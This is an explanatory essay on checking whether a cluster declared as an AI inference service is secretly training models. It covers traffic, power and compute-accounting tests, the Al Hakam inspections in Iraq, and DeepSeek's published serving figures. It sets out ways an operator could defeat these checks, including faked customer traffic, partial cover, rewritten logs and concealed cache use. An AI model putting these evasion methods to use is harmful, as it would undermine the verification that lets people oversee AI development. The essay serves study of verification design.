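# Checking a Claimed AI Inference Service Against Its User Traffic

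## Training, inference and what a cluster shows to outsiders

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it behaves. Training changes the weights, while inference runs the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to customers' questions. Both run on a cluster, a group of AI chips at one site that can work on the same job, and an outside observer may have trouble telling which is happening. Under an agreement to limit training, the cluster's operator could therefore train a new model and claim that the machines only answer customers. A real service receives requests from real people and sends answers out of the site, so an inspector could check the operator's claim against this evidence. The question is how much that check would establish.

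### Two jobs for the same chips

Models process text as tokens, units of about four characters of English. In pretraining, the first big stage of training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. Software measures the error in these predictions and calculates the small change to each weight that would reduce it. Together, these changes form the gradient. The cluster applies them and moves on to the next portion of text, repeating the process for weeks or months. Thousands of chips share the work. Each group processes a different slice of the text, and at every step the groups pool their gradients so that all copies of the model stay the same. Because a gradient holds one number per weight, pooling moves a great deal of data between machines when a model has hundreds of billions of weights. Developers then train the model further, in what is called post-training, to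 make it useful and well behaved. Part of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

Inference does not change the weights. It has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips read all the input tokens in parallel and store intermediate results. In the second, called decode, they write the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. The chips have to fetch the weights from memory again for every token they write, so operators group many customers' requests into a batch so that one fetch serves all of them.

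Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A training step starts by predicting the next token, as inference does, and then computes the gradient. By the usual rule of thumb, the whole step takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. A chip that is good at one job is generally good at the other, and an operator can switch a cluster between them by loading different software. Manufacturers could perhaps design chips that are useful only for inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists such chips among the things whose development must start early, so an inspector can't count on them yet.

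### Why claim to be serving customers

If an agreement limits training, a commercial inference service is the obvious innocent explanation for a large cluster. It accounts for the number of chips, the electricity use and the round-the-clock operation. It also gives the operator a respectable reason to keep inspectors out, since customers' conversations are private and the model weights are valuable. An operator with a real service could also overstate how much of the cluster the service needs and train on the rest. This partial cover is likely to be harder to detect than a service with no customers.

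Honest operators also have difficulty proving what a data center is used for, because showing that the building exists does not show what runs inside it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from researchers at the US think tank RAND and elsewhere, describes a large leap from locating a data center to determining its use.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recently announced a training delay, which is the sort of claim that outsiders would like to check. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions) and the security around its weights. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January,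 according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Its existing models stay available in the meantime (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). Anthropic therefore has customers to serve whether or not it is pretraining anything, so an outsider can't tell from the service alone whether pretraining has been delayed.

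Readers noticed the difficulty within hours. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposted the key paragraph on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter asked whether anyone could know if the pause was meaningful. The commenter suggested, without evidence, that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would spend the computing time on post-training instead. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. Nobody in the thread suggested a measurement that could settle the question.

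Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, proposes that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and describes this as the key step for making such commitments verifiable. The precedent is bank supervisors who sit alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators on these terms, according to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. This arrangement suits a company that wants outsiders to check it, but Amodei concedes in the September essay that verifying compliance between rival governments is a challenge. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They have been vaguer about limits on the technology itself. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November,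 Donald Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China's official account gave the subject one line, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. A training limit between the two countries, enforced by an inspector, is still hypothetical.

### One request, from phone to chip and back

A customer types a 50-token question into a chat app. The app adds the earlier conversation and the account details, encrypts everything and sends it over the phone company's network, which passes it to other carriers. The request usually goes to a front-end server before it reaches a cluster. That server may belong to the operator or to a separate company, and may be hundreds of kilometres from the nearest AI chip. It decrypts the request, checks the account and picks a cluster with spare capacity. A large service may run on several clusters, and the customer cannot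 know which one will answer.

The request, encrypted again, travels by fibre to the chosen site. It enters through the gateway, the equipment that connects the site's own network to the outside world. Traffic that crosses the gateway is called external traffic, with incoming traffic known as ingress and outgoing traffic as egress. Behind the gateway, software splits the text into tokens and puts the request into a batch with other customers' requests. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so a group of chips holds a copy and exchanges intermediate results many times for every token. These exchanges are internal traffic and never leave the building. The chips process the 50 tokens and the earlier conversation together, then generate the answer. Software turns each token back into text and sends it out through the gateway almost as soon as the chips produce it, so the answer appears gradually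 on the customer's screen.

A 300-token answer is about 1,200 characters of text. Encryption and packaging add to that, but the data leaving the site is still tiny compared with the data the chips exchanged to produce the answer.

Scher and Thiergart build a proposal on this difference. An inspector would let a group of, say, 128 chips keep fast links to one another but limit the group's outside connection so that it could carry the tokens of an inference service but not the gradients of a training run. Each group could still serve customers, but many groups together could no longer train a large model efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think that minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough, given physical access to the chips. Without such a restriction, a training run that stays inside one large cluster can pool its gradients over the internal network and send almost nothing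 through the gateway, so low traffic there does not show that the chips are idle.

### Four places to watch from

An observer could follow the customer's request from the public internet, from the network carrier, at the site's gateway or inside the cluster.

Anyone on the public internet can open an account without special permission, send requests, time the replies and look for other people who use the service. These checks show that a service exists and roughly how it behaves, but not which cluster did the work, and they reveal little about how many other requests that cluster handled. Baker and colleagues list further limits of checking public AI products. Such checks miss any deployment that isn't public. A dishonest operator might recognise the tester, for instance by network address or by the wording of the requests, and give that tester special treatment, though they add that recognising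 tests may be difficult. A model's behaviour also doesn't reveal its training history. A more basic problem for a claim about one particular cluster is that the service can work perfectly while most of the chips do something else.

The carrier, the company whose fibre runs to the site, is better placed because it can measure how much data passes in each direction from minute to minute, the sizes and timing of the packets, and the network addresses at either end, although encryption hides the content. If all requests come through the operator's own front-end servers, the carrier may see only one large stream between two of the operator's sites, with all the customers' traffic mixed together. Some operators own or lease their fibre, so there may be no independent carrier to ask. An inspector needs the cooperation of the carrier and, in practice, of the government that regulates it, but does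 not necessarily need the operator's consent. An intelligence agency might collect the data without asking anyone. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence, including intercepting signals, among the methods that a state may be able to use unilaterally, though third parties then find the evidence harder to verify.

An inspector at the gateway could count all the traffic entering and leaving a particular cluster, provided that every cable passes through the gateway. If the operator helped decrypt the traffic, the inspector could also count requests, tokens and accounts. The inspector would need the operator's permission and physical access to the site, as well as the host government's consent under an international agreement. The operator already logs this traffic, but an operator who would lie about the cluster could also edit the logs, so several proposals put a device that both sides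 trust at the gateway.

An inspector can learn the most from inside the cluster. Internal traffic can show whether thousands of chips are combining gradients in step or small groups are working on separate requests. Power meters show how hard the chips are working. With access to the chips' memory and code, an inspector could in principle find out what the job is. One method Baker and colleagues examine is a tap on the links between chips, which would intercept the data they exchange so that a secure computer could look for discrepancies with the declared use. The operator would have to accept more here than at any other observation point, because a badly designed tap could leak model weights, trade secrets or customers' conversations. Much of the equipment was still unbuilt or untried when the paper appeared in July 2025, and the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware next to the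 chips.

### The place of user traffic in verification

Baker and colleagues divide verification into three tasks, which helps show where user traffic can contribute. Inspectors have to check that the declared uses of AI chips are what the operator says they are and comply with the rules. They also have to find any undeclared uses of the clusters they know about, and make sure that nobody has a hidden cluster or a large, scattered collection of chips that does the same job.

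A hypothetical operator has 10,000 chips and declares that all of them answer customers' requests with one particular model. Checking the declared use means finding out whether that model produced the answers, while looking for undeclared uses means finding out whether the answers account for all of the chips' time. Over 30 days the cluster has 7.2 million chip-hours (10,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days). If genuine requests account for only 4.3 million of them, 2.9 million are left over, about what 4,000 chips would supply by running without a break. If that continued for several months, it would meet Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale computing, which is thousands of high-end chips used over multiple months. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of bookkeeping compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what the chips did, inspectors check the register, and the operator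 then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call that last argument non-trivial for most ways of classifying what chips do.

User traffic is relevant to the first two parts. Inspectors can test the declared model against recorded requests, and the volume of requests limits how much work the customers can have caused. Baker and colleagues propose six main layers of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the links between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. User traffic is not one of them. They think a full version of any of the six should be able to verify compliance by itself. They class open-source information, which would include most of what an observer can learn from the public internet, as a less robust supplement.

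Traffic at a declared site cannot reveal a second, undeclared site. Baker and colleagues reason that a violator trying to avoid detection will target whichever part of the verification is easiest to beat, so the overall chance of detection is only as high as the chance at the weakest part. However, they note that small violations in several places could add up, such as some unexplained chip-hours at a known cluster and a modest hidden cluster. An inspector would have to consider this before dismissing a small surplus of chip-hours as measurement error.

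## What a match or a mismatch can prove

An inspector who compares an operator's claim with the traffic at the gateway is running a consistency test. The test needs a claim about what the cluster does, the range of values that the claim predicts, a measurement, and a tolerance. The measurement has to be an independent observable, meaning that the operator is not the only one who sets or reports its value. The tolerance is how far outside the range a reading can fall and still be attributed to instrument error or ordinary variation. A reading within the range plus the tolerance is a match, and any other reading is a mismatch.

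Suppose an operator claims that a cluster serves office workers in a single country. From similar services, the inspector expects outbound traffic at 3 a.m. to be between 20% and 50% of the afternoon peak, and allows five percentage points either way. The claim passes if the carrier's counters show 52% and fails if they show 90%. These figures are invented, but in a real test too, the inspector should fix the range and the tolerance before seeing the reading, because afterwards each side can argue for a range that suits it. A wide tolerance makes honest operators less likely to fail, but it also makes it easier for dishonest ones to pass.

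Economists have applied this logic to national statistics by comparing China's reported GDP growth with its energy consumption and taking discrepancies as a sign that the growth figures were exaggerated. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes this comparison and suggests a similar check for finding unauthorized data centers. The economists did not have to recalculate China's GDP, which would be the equivalent of compute accounting with its register of every job. A consistency test examines only one consequence of the operator's claim, so it takes less work and is less intrusive than compute accounting, but it leaves more unexplained.

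This check also differs from workload classification, in which the inspector tries to identify directly what the chips are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a classifier whose alarm indicates training. It looks for the repeating rhythm of training steps in a data center's total power use. On simulated data in which the operator made no attempt to hide the training, it detected at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

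*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes something closer to a consistency test, using one high-end Nvidia chip. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of the electric current the chip drew while it was idle or doing inference. The model raised an alarm whenever the current did not resemble those recordings. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, even though it had been given no examples of training. It was also in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared but ordinary non-AI calculations. A classifier that had learned to recognize training correctly raised no alarm during those calculations. An alarm from the first model therefore means only that the chip did undeclared work, which may not have been training.

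### Why a match proves so little

The argument for trusting a cluster that passes can look sound:

1. A real inference service produces a certain pattern of traffic.
2. This cluster shows that pattern.
3. Therefore, this cluster is a real inference service.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. To reach the conclusion, the inspector needs a stronger first premise, that *only* a real service produces the pattern. To show compliance with a training limit, the inspector needs an even stronger one, that only a service that occupies the whole cluster produces the pattern.

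An operator can break the first of these conditions by imitating customers, sending requests to its own cluster from outside and letting the chips answer them. Monitoring the chips' activity wouldn't necessarily expose this. Scher and Thiergart describe an arrangement in which operators show that their chips' activity matches an approved signature, such as a particular Llama model running on 128 chips. Scher and Thiergart expect answers about sports to look very similar to answers about cybersecurity in such data. That helps privacy, but by the same reasoning, a question from the operator's own script would look much like a question from a customer.

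Partial cover, in which a real service hides training on some of the chips, requires no fake traffic. Even if 4,000 of a cluster's 10,000 chips are training a model, every request at the gateway can come from a real person, traffic can rise and fall with the working day, and any customer would vouch for the service. The cluster does serve customers, as claimed, but the implication that it does nothing else is false. Only the volume of traffic can be used to test that implication. The larger the error in estimating how many chips the traffic needs, the more training could go undetected.

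A mismatch supports a stronger inference than a match does. If a real service must produce the pattern and the cluster doesn't show it, then the cluster isn't running the service that the operator described. But this prediction assumes that the service is working normally, with the customers and load the operator expected, so a mismatch shows only that the operator's description or at least one of these assumptions is wrong. A new site may have its chips weeks before it has customers. A large customer may have left. An outage may have sent the requests to another cluster, or the operator may be holding chips idle for a busy season.

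Still, an inspector can test these innocent explanations. Customers notice when an outage begins and ends, idle chips draw little power, and a customer who left can confirm the date.

### Putting numbers on it

Suppose that 5% of declared inference clusters are cheating. Suppose also that a certain test produces a mismatch at 40% of cheating sites, because the rest have good cover, and at 10% of honest sites, for the innocent reasons above. These rates are for illustration only. Among 1,000 clusters, the results would be:

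| | Mismatch | Match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Honest | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

A mismatch raises the probability that a site is cheating from 5% to about 17%, since 20 of the 115 sites with a mismatch are cheating. A match lowers the probability from 5% to about 3%, since 30 of the 885 sites with a match are cheating. An inspector who accused every operator with a mismatch would be wrong about five times in six, and one who cleared every operator with a match would miss 30 of the 50 cheats.

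The same calculation is quicker in odds. Before the test, the odds of cheating are 1 to 19. A mismatch is four times as common at cheating sites as at honest ones (40% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 19. A match is two-thirds as common at cheating sites (60% against 90%), so it multiplies the odds by two-thirds. If cheating sites imitated real traffic well enough to fail no more often than honest ones, both multipliers would be one and neither result would change the odds.

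The test could be improved by reducing false alarms or by catching more cheating. If better tolerances cut mismatches at honest sites from 10% to 1%, a mismatch would mean a 68% chance of cheating, but the chance after a match would still be 3%. If the test instead caught 90% of cheats, with honest sites still failing 10% of the time, the chance of cheating after a match would be only 0.6%. An agreement meant to clear operators therefore needs tests that are hard to beat, not just fewer false alarms.

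The starting probability also matters. If a whistleblower's report had already raised it to 20%, a mismatch on the original test would raise it to 50%.

### Several tests, one source

A second test can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. This means that among honest sites, failing one test doesn't make failing the other more likely, and the same is true among cheating sites. In the example, mismatches on two independent tests with the same error rates would raise the probability of cheating to about 46%.

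Tests that use the operator's logs don't meet this condition. An inspector might find that the number of requests, the number of tokens and the total on customers' bills all fit the declared service. But if the operator's software computes all three from one log, anyone who can rewrite the log can make them agree, so the three checks amount to one piece of evidence. If the first result already determines the other two, a mismatch leaves the probability at 17% however many figures the inspector checks.

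Several mismatches can also share one innocent cause. An outage reduces requests, egress and power use at the same time, so three instruments owned by three different parties would all show a mismatch. Separate ownership protects against a forged record but not against this. Wasil and colleagues hope that several imperfect methods will cover one another's weaknesses, like stacked slices of Swiss cheese, but that works only if the methods have different weaknesses.

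The prediction must also be independent of the operator. In Kimpson's experiment, the current probe was outside the operator's control, but the recordings of declared work came from the chip under inspection. When Kimpson mixed some training into those recordings, the monitor missed hidden training and raised no alarm on declared work. Kimpson calls this a silent failure. The failure was loud when the recordings left out declared idle time. The alarm was then on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which any inspector would notice. One way to look for silent failures is to run some known training and see whether the alarm goes off. This exposed one of the silent monitors, but another detected plain training and still missed a better-hidden run.

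An inspector who learned what "normal" user traffic looks like from the operator's own past traffic would face the same problem. It would be safer to use figures from other services or run a trial with traffic the inspector knows to be fake.

### Al Hakam

UN inspectors in Iraq spent years testing a commercial cover story against physical evidence. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up any biological weapons and created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to verify that it had. Iraq said it had none. In May 1991 it declared Al Hakam, a desert complex about 60 kilometres from Baghdad, as a legitimate biological plant. In September, it told the first inspectors to arrive that the plant made single-cell protein, an animal feed grown from microbes such as yeast. Al Hakam had in fact been Iraq's main biological weapons factory. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General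 on the status of the implementation* (1995) gives Iraq's eventual account, in which the plant made about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990.

The first measurements supported Iraq's account. Inspectors took samples from the equipment in September 1991, and an outside laboratory found no biological weapons agents. The inspectors later learned that Iraq had cleaned its sites before they came. They also saw that the production equipment lacked the containment that the manufacturing standards they knew would require for dangerous microbes, and assumed that nobody could have made weapons there. Iraq later explained that it had accepted a moderate risk of contaminating the air, according to UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), a history by UNSCOM's successor. The inspectors had tested the weapons explanation as well as the feed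 explanation, but had wrongly predicted what equipment a weapons plant would have. An internal inspection report in 1994 still concluded that Al Hakam could not be used for biological weapons, which infuriated some members of the team, according to a former official's account in the chronology CBW Events.

Other evidence did not fit the feed story. In their September 1991 report, the inspectors noted air-defence units around the perimeter, bunker-style buildings, hasty construction and a weak economic case for the product. The animal house had expensive air filters that a feed plant would not need. Iraq planned a fermenter that would yield about 500 tonnes of protein a year, while Rehab Taha, a senior scientist at the plant, put the country's needs at 200,000 to 250,000 tonnes. Richard Spertzel, who led UNSCOM's biological team, also thought the existing tanks were far too small. Most producers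 "scoff at anything under 100,000" litres, he told The Christian Science Monitor for its article *The inspections maze*.

Al Hakam did produce 6.5 tonnes of feed protein from beer waste and about 50 tonnes of a bacterial pesticide for corn in 1994. UNSCOM analysed the pesticide in 1995 and found that the bacteria lacked the gene for the toxin that kills insects. UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme* offers a possible innocent explanation, that the strain was unstable and lost the gene during production. One colony still had the gene, and nobody had sampled the original stock. Iraq admitted in 1995 that the feed project was a cover story, and UNMOVIC concluded that the pesticide was part of it too, probably because the feed alone had not been convincing. By then the cover was protecting past work, the buildings and the know-how. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq resumed making weapons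 after 1991.

The mismatch that did most to discredit Iraq's story was in its supplies of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. Iraq had imported nearly 39,000 kilograms in 1988 and said that they were for diagnosis in hospitals. UNSCOM (1995) reported to the Security Council in April that Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. The imports would therefore have lasted nearly two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed them for only four or five years. They came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, while hospitals need packages of a kilogram or less. About 17 tons of the media were missing.

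Iraq had an answer to each point, and UNSCOM tested the answers. Iraq called the import a one-time mistake, but UNSCOM had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990. Iraq said that rioters had destroyed the missing media in regional hospitals after the war, but it had never resupplied those hospitals, despite having plenty of the same media in good condition. It produced documents showing deliveries, then admitted that it had "recreated" them. In July 1995 it drafted new figures for how much agent it had made and how much media it had used. The inspectors strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted both sets of figures to account for the missing tons, in which case their agreement was not evidence that either was accurate.

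Confirmation came almost four years after the first visit. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents at Al Hakam but denied putting them into weapons. Hussein Kamel, the general who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August, and within days Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads. UNSCOM then obtained a large cache of documents. In 1996 samples from the plant's dump sites contained raised levels of anthrax spores, and Iraq destroyed the complex under UN supervision. The mismatches had given inspectors reason to keep investigating and helped them decide what to question Iraq about, but the proof came from admissions, documents and physical samples.

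The inspectors' suspicions about Al Hakam were right, but a vaccine plant at Al Dawrah, in the suburbs of Baghdad, is a closer parallel to an inference cluster that an operator has switched to training. A foreign company had built the plant to make a vaccine for foot-and-mouth disease. In 1990 Iraq suspended vaccine production and made botulinum toxin there instead. Inspectors who visited between 1991 and 1995 recognized that the plant could make such agents, but they saw no change to its original design and judged it legitimate. They learned about the toxin production when Iraq declared it in August 1995.

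UNSCOM had unusual advantages. It worked under a Security Council mandate after a military defeat, and it had the power to go anywhere at any time. According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, that power is unlikely to be a model for other inspections. An AI inspector with fewer powers might take longer, and four years is already much longer than a training run of weeks or months.

### False alarms and who is to blame

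The inspectors in Iraq also followed many false leads. Governments gave them lists of sites that intelligence agencies suspected of biological weapons work. None of the listed sites they inspected turned out to be involved, and the lists omitted Al Hakam and Al Dawrah, which were involved.

An automated system could generate false leads much faster. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate 10,000 chips with a monitor each would produce more than 1,000 alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine readings across chips or over time before acting on an alarm. Longer observation can also reveal cheating that short observations miss. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day their method still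 caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not by itself establish a violation. An agreement on AI could set out the stages of that investigation in advance. The operator would first have a few days to explain the mismatch, and the inspector would check the explanation against someone else's records, such as those of the carrier or the electricity company. If the explanation failed that check, the inspector could measure more closely for a month, then visit the site, and only then refer the matter to the governments. A 17% chance of cheating justifies asking for an explanation but not making an accusation. Fixed stages also help keep inspectors from treating every glitch as a breach, which would soon drive honest parties out of the agreement,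 or accepting every excuse about faulty equipment, which would give cheats an easy way to explain a mismatch.

The procedure also needs a rule for operators who stop answering. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when an operator refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. The second rule is easier to apply because the inspector does not have to prove what the operator was hiding.

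Even a confirmed violation may not reveal who was responsible. A customer may be secretly training a model on chips rented from the company that runs the cluster, or the company itself may be cheating, either on its government's orders or without its government's knowledge. Traffic at the gateway would look the same in each case. Iraq's leaders used this ambiguity in August 1995, when they told UNSCOM that Hussein Kamel had hidden the weapons programmes from them as well. An agreement could hold the host state responsible for every declared cluster on its territory, so that the state would be in breach even before investigators knew who was to blame.

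## Volume: from chips to tokens to bytes

To detect partial cover, an inspector has to estimate how many chips the customers' traffic needs and compare that with how many the site has. Two multiplications connect the chips to the traffic:

- chips × tokens per chip per second = tokens per second
- tokens per second × bytes per token = egress in bytes per second

Suppose each chip in a cluster of 10,000 writes 1,000 tokens per second. A token of English text is about four characters, at one byte each, so the cluster should send about 40 million bytes per second, or 320 megabits per second (Mbit/s) at eight bits per byte. An inspector at the gateway can work backwards from the measured traffic. A reading of 192 Mbit/s would mean 6 million tokens per second, which is the work of 6,000 chips, and the operator would have to explain what the other 4,000 were doing.

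The figures of 1,000 tokens and four bytes are only assumptions. Both vary enormously between services, and a dishonest operator would choose values that make the traffic account for every chip.

### How many tokens a chip produces

A larger model needs more work per token, roughly two arithmetic operations for every weight it uses. Many of the largest models are divided into sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token, according to *DeepSeek R1 0528*, a page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. It therefore needs about 74 billion operations per token. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a proposal for verifying inference clusters, assumes that one of today's largest models uses 400 billion weights per token, or 800 billion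 operations. If arithmetic were the only limit, a chip could process about 11 times as many tokens with R1 as with the larger model.

The hardware matters about as much. According to Nvidia, 72 of its new Vera Rubin chips produced 1,183,327 tokens per second on a benchmark that uses R1, or about 16,400 each, while 288 of its earlier GB300 chips produced 2,705,130, or about 9,400 each. The gap can be wider on other tasks. vLLM (2026), the project behind a popular program for serving models, reports that each Vera Rubin chip delivers 7.8 times the throughput of an older GB200 chip when users get answers at the same speed on both.

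An inspector can't work out these rates from a chip's arithmetic speed alone. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index from the research group Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. The links can make a large difference. In SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, a rack that joins 72 chips with fast links produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens per chip as smaller servers with chips of the same generation. But at the highest speeds per user, the smaller servers were cheaper per token.

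Software alone can change the rate. When DeepSeek released its v4 model, the software for running it on AMD chips worked badly. Within 26 days, AMD's engineers had made it more than 100 times faster, according to SemiAnalysis. Few gains are that large, but an inspector's figure for a particular model and chip could be out of date within weeks.

Operators also choose how fast each customer gets an answer, and faster answers use more chip time. Larger batches of requests produce more tokens in total, but each customer waits longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports November results for one class of Vera Rubin machine. With 1,536 requests at once, the machine produced 48,929 tokens per second, or about 32 per user. With five, it produced only 804, or 161 per user, so total output differed by a factor of about 60 on the same type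 of hardware.

An operator could use this to explain a large number of chips by saying its customers pay for fast answers. Anyone with an account can check the speed by timing a long reply, unless the operator recognises the tester.

Even a busy service does not use all its chips all the time, because it needs spare capacity for peak hours and breakdowns. China's industry ministry put the utilisation of the country's computing facilities at 71.4% in mid-2026, according to a Korean-language article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). The figure covers computing facilities in general, not only AI services. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have the equivalent of 2,860 idle, and no one could tell from traffic alone whether those chips were really idle or were training models.

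A chip's rate is even harder to check when only its operator has the chip. OpenAI published the first results for its own inference chip, Jalapeño, in August 2026 (*Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*). An inspector can rent Nvidia chips and test the manufacturer's figures, but would need OpenAI's cooperation to test Jalapeño.

### DeepSeek's day

DeepSeek has published enough figures about its service to try the calculation on a real case. DeepSeek's *Day 6*, a technical note that the company released with some of its code, covers the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. During that period, the R1 and V3 models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. These totals include all requests from the website, the app and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models.

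The service ran on servers called nodes, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, and used an average of 226.75 nodes, or 1,814 chips. Some nodes did prefill, reading an average of 73,700 tokens per second each, and others did decode, writing 14,800. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so:

1. 608 billion input tokens a day is 7.04 million per second. At 73,700 per node, that needs 95.5 nodes.
2. 168 billion output tokens a day is 1.94 million per second. At 14,800 per node, that needs 131.4 nodes.
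3. Together that makes 226.9 nodes, against the 226.75 that DeepSeek stated.

This agreement to within 0.1% may not confirm DeepSeek's figures. DeepSeek describes both rates as averages. If its engineers calculated them by dividing the day's tokens by the time the nodes spent on each job, reversing the division must give back the number of nodes, even if the original figures were false. This explanation is more likely than a separate benchmark, because benchmark rates would match this closely only if the nodes had run at benchmark speed all day, with no idle time.

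The calculation can still catch mistakes. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview*, a version of the note on the blog DeepSeek AI Insights, gives the same two rates per chip instead of per node. At those rates, the traffic would have needed only 28 nodes, so the blog must be wrong. But the calculation would miss an operator who altered all the figures together, as UNSCOM suspected Iraq of doing with its growth media.

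An independent check could start from what the hardware can do. For 342 billion of the 608 billion input tokens, the service reused intermediate results it had cached from earlier requests. Requests often repeat earlier text, for instance when an app resends a conversation with each new question. The chips had to process the other 266 billion input tokens from scratch and generate 168 billion output tokens. At 74 billion operations per token, this required about 3.2 × 10²² operations.

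DeepSeek's software for multiplying tables of numbers reaches about 1,350 trillion operations per second on this family of chips. At that speed, 34 nodes, or 15% of the stated number, could have done the day's arithmetic. This does not mean that the other 85% were doing something else, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and each output token drew on an average of 4,989 tokens of stored text. The calculation shows that DeepSeek's claim is physically possible, but it is also consistent with a service that needed half as many nodes.

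A more detailed model of the hardware could narrow that range. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, derives DeepSeek's performance from the properties of the hardware. It finds, for example, that each node does more work when the model is spread over more nodes. An inspector could use such an estimate to judge an operator's stated rates without relying on the operator's logs.

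Caching gives a dishonest operator another figure to manipulate. Suppose DeepSeek had received the same 608 billion input tokens but found none of them in its cache. If cached tokens take almost no chip time, prefill would have needed about 218 nodes instead of 95, and the whole service about 350. An operator that concealed its use of the cache could therefore use the same traffic to justify over 120 extra nodes, or nearly 1,000 chips.

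DeepSeek has said openly that its service also left some nodes free for training. It uses all its nodes for inference at the daytime peak and moves some to research and training at night, when there are fewer requests. The service used 278 nodes at its peak, 51 more than its average over the 24 hours. On average, 18% of the peak capacity was therefore available for other work, or 9,840 chip-hours a day.

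DeepSeek was under no training limit, but an operator whose agreement included one could secretly do the same thing. An inspector who measured the traffic only in the afternoon would find enough requests to occupy every node. The measurement therefore has to cover whole days, and the inspector has to compare the result with all the chips at the site, including any not serving customers at the time.

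### How many bytes a token takes up

As plain text, at four bytes per token, DeepSeek's 168 billion output tokens come to 672 billion bytes. Spread over the day, that averages 62 Mbit/s, which a good home internet connection could carry.

The real traffic would have been larger, because a service usually sends each token, or a few at a time, in a separate message with labels that identify its contents for the customer's software. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this packaging adds about 200 bytes per token, which it treats as an upper bound because a message may hold several tokens. Lucid Computing assumes far less. In its example, a rack of 72 chips writes about 100,000 tokens and sends out 1 to 2 million bytes per second, or 10 to 20 bytes per token.

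| Assumption | Bytes per output token | Average egress for DeepSeek's day |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 4 | 62 Mbit/s |
| Lucid Computing's example | 10–20 | 160–310 Mbit/s |
| A separate message for each token | about 200 | about 3,100 Mbit/s |

The highest estimate is 50 times the lowest. An inspector who measured 3,100 Mbit/s and knew nothing else could not tell whether the traffic came from DeepSeek's 227 nodes or from a service that sent plain text from 50 times as many nodes (about 90,000 chips). A byte count alone is therefore weak evidence of how many tokens a cluster has written.

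Pictures and video widen the range further. A one-megabyte picture takes up as many bytes as 250,000 tokens of plain text, but producing it doesn't take a fixed amount of work relative to writing that much text. Pictures that customers send in also take up more bytes per token than text, and Lucid Computing allows 50 to 150 bytes for each token that a model reads from an image. A service might also return embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text so that software can search for similar ones. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack doing a lot of this work could send out 10 million bytes per second, at least five times as much as for text.

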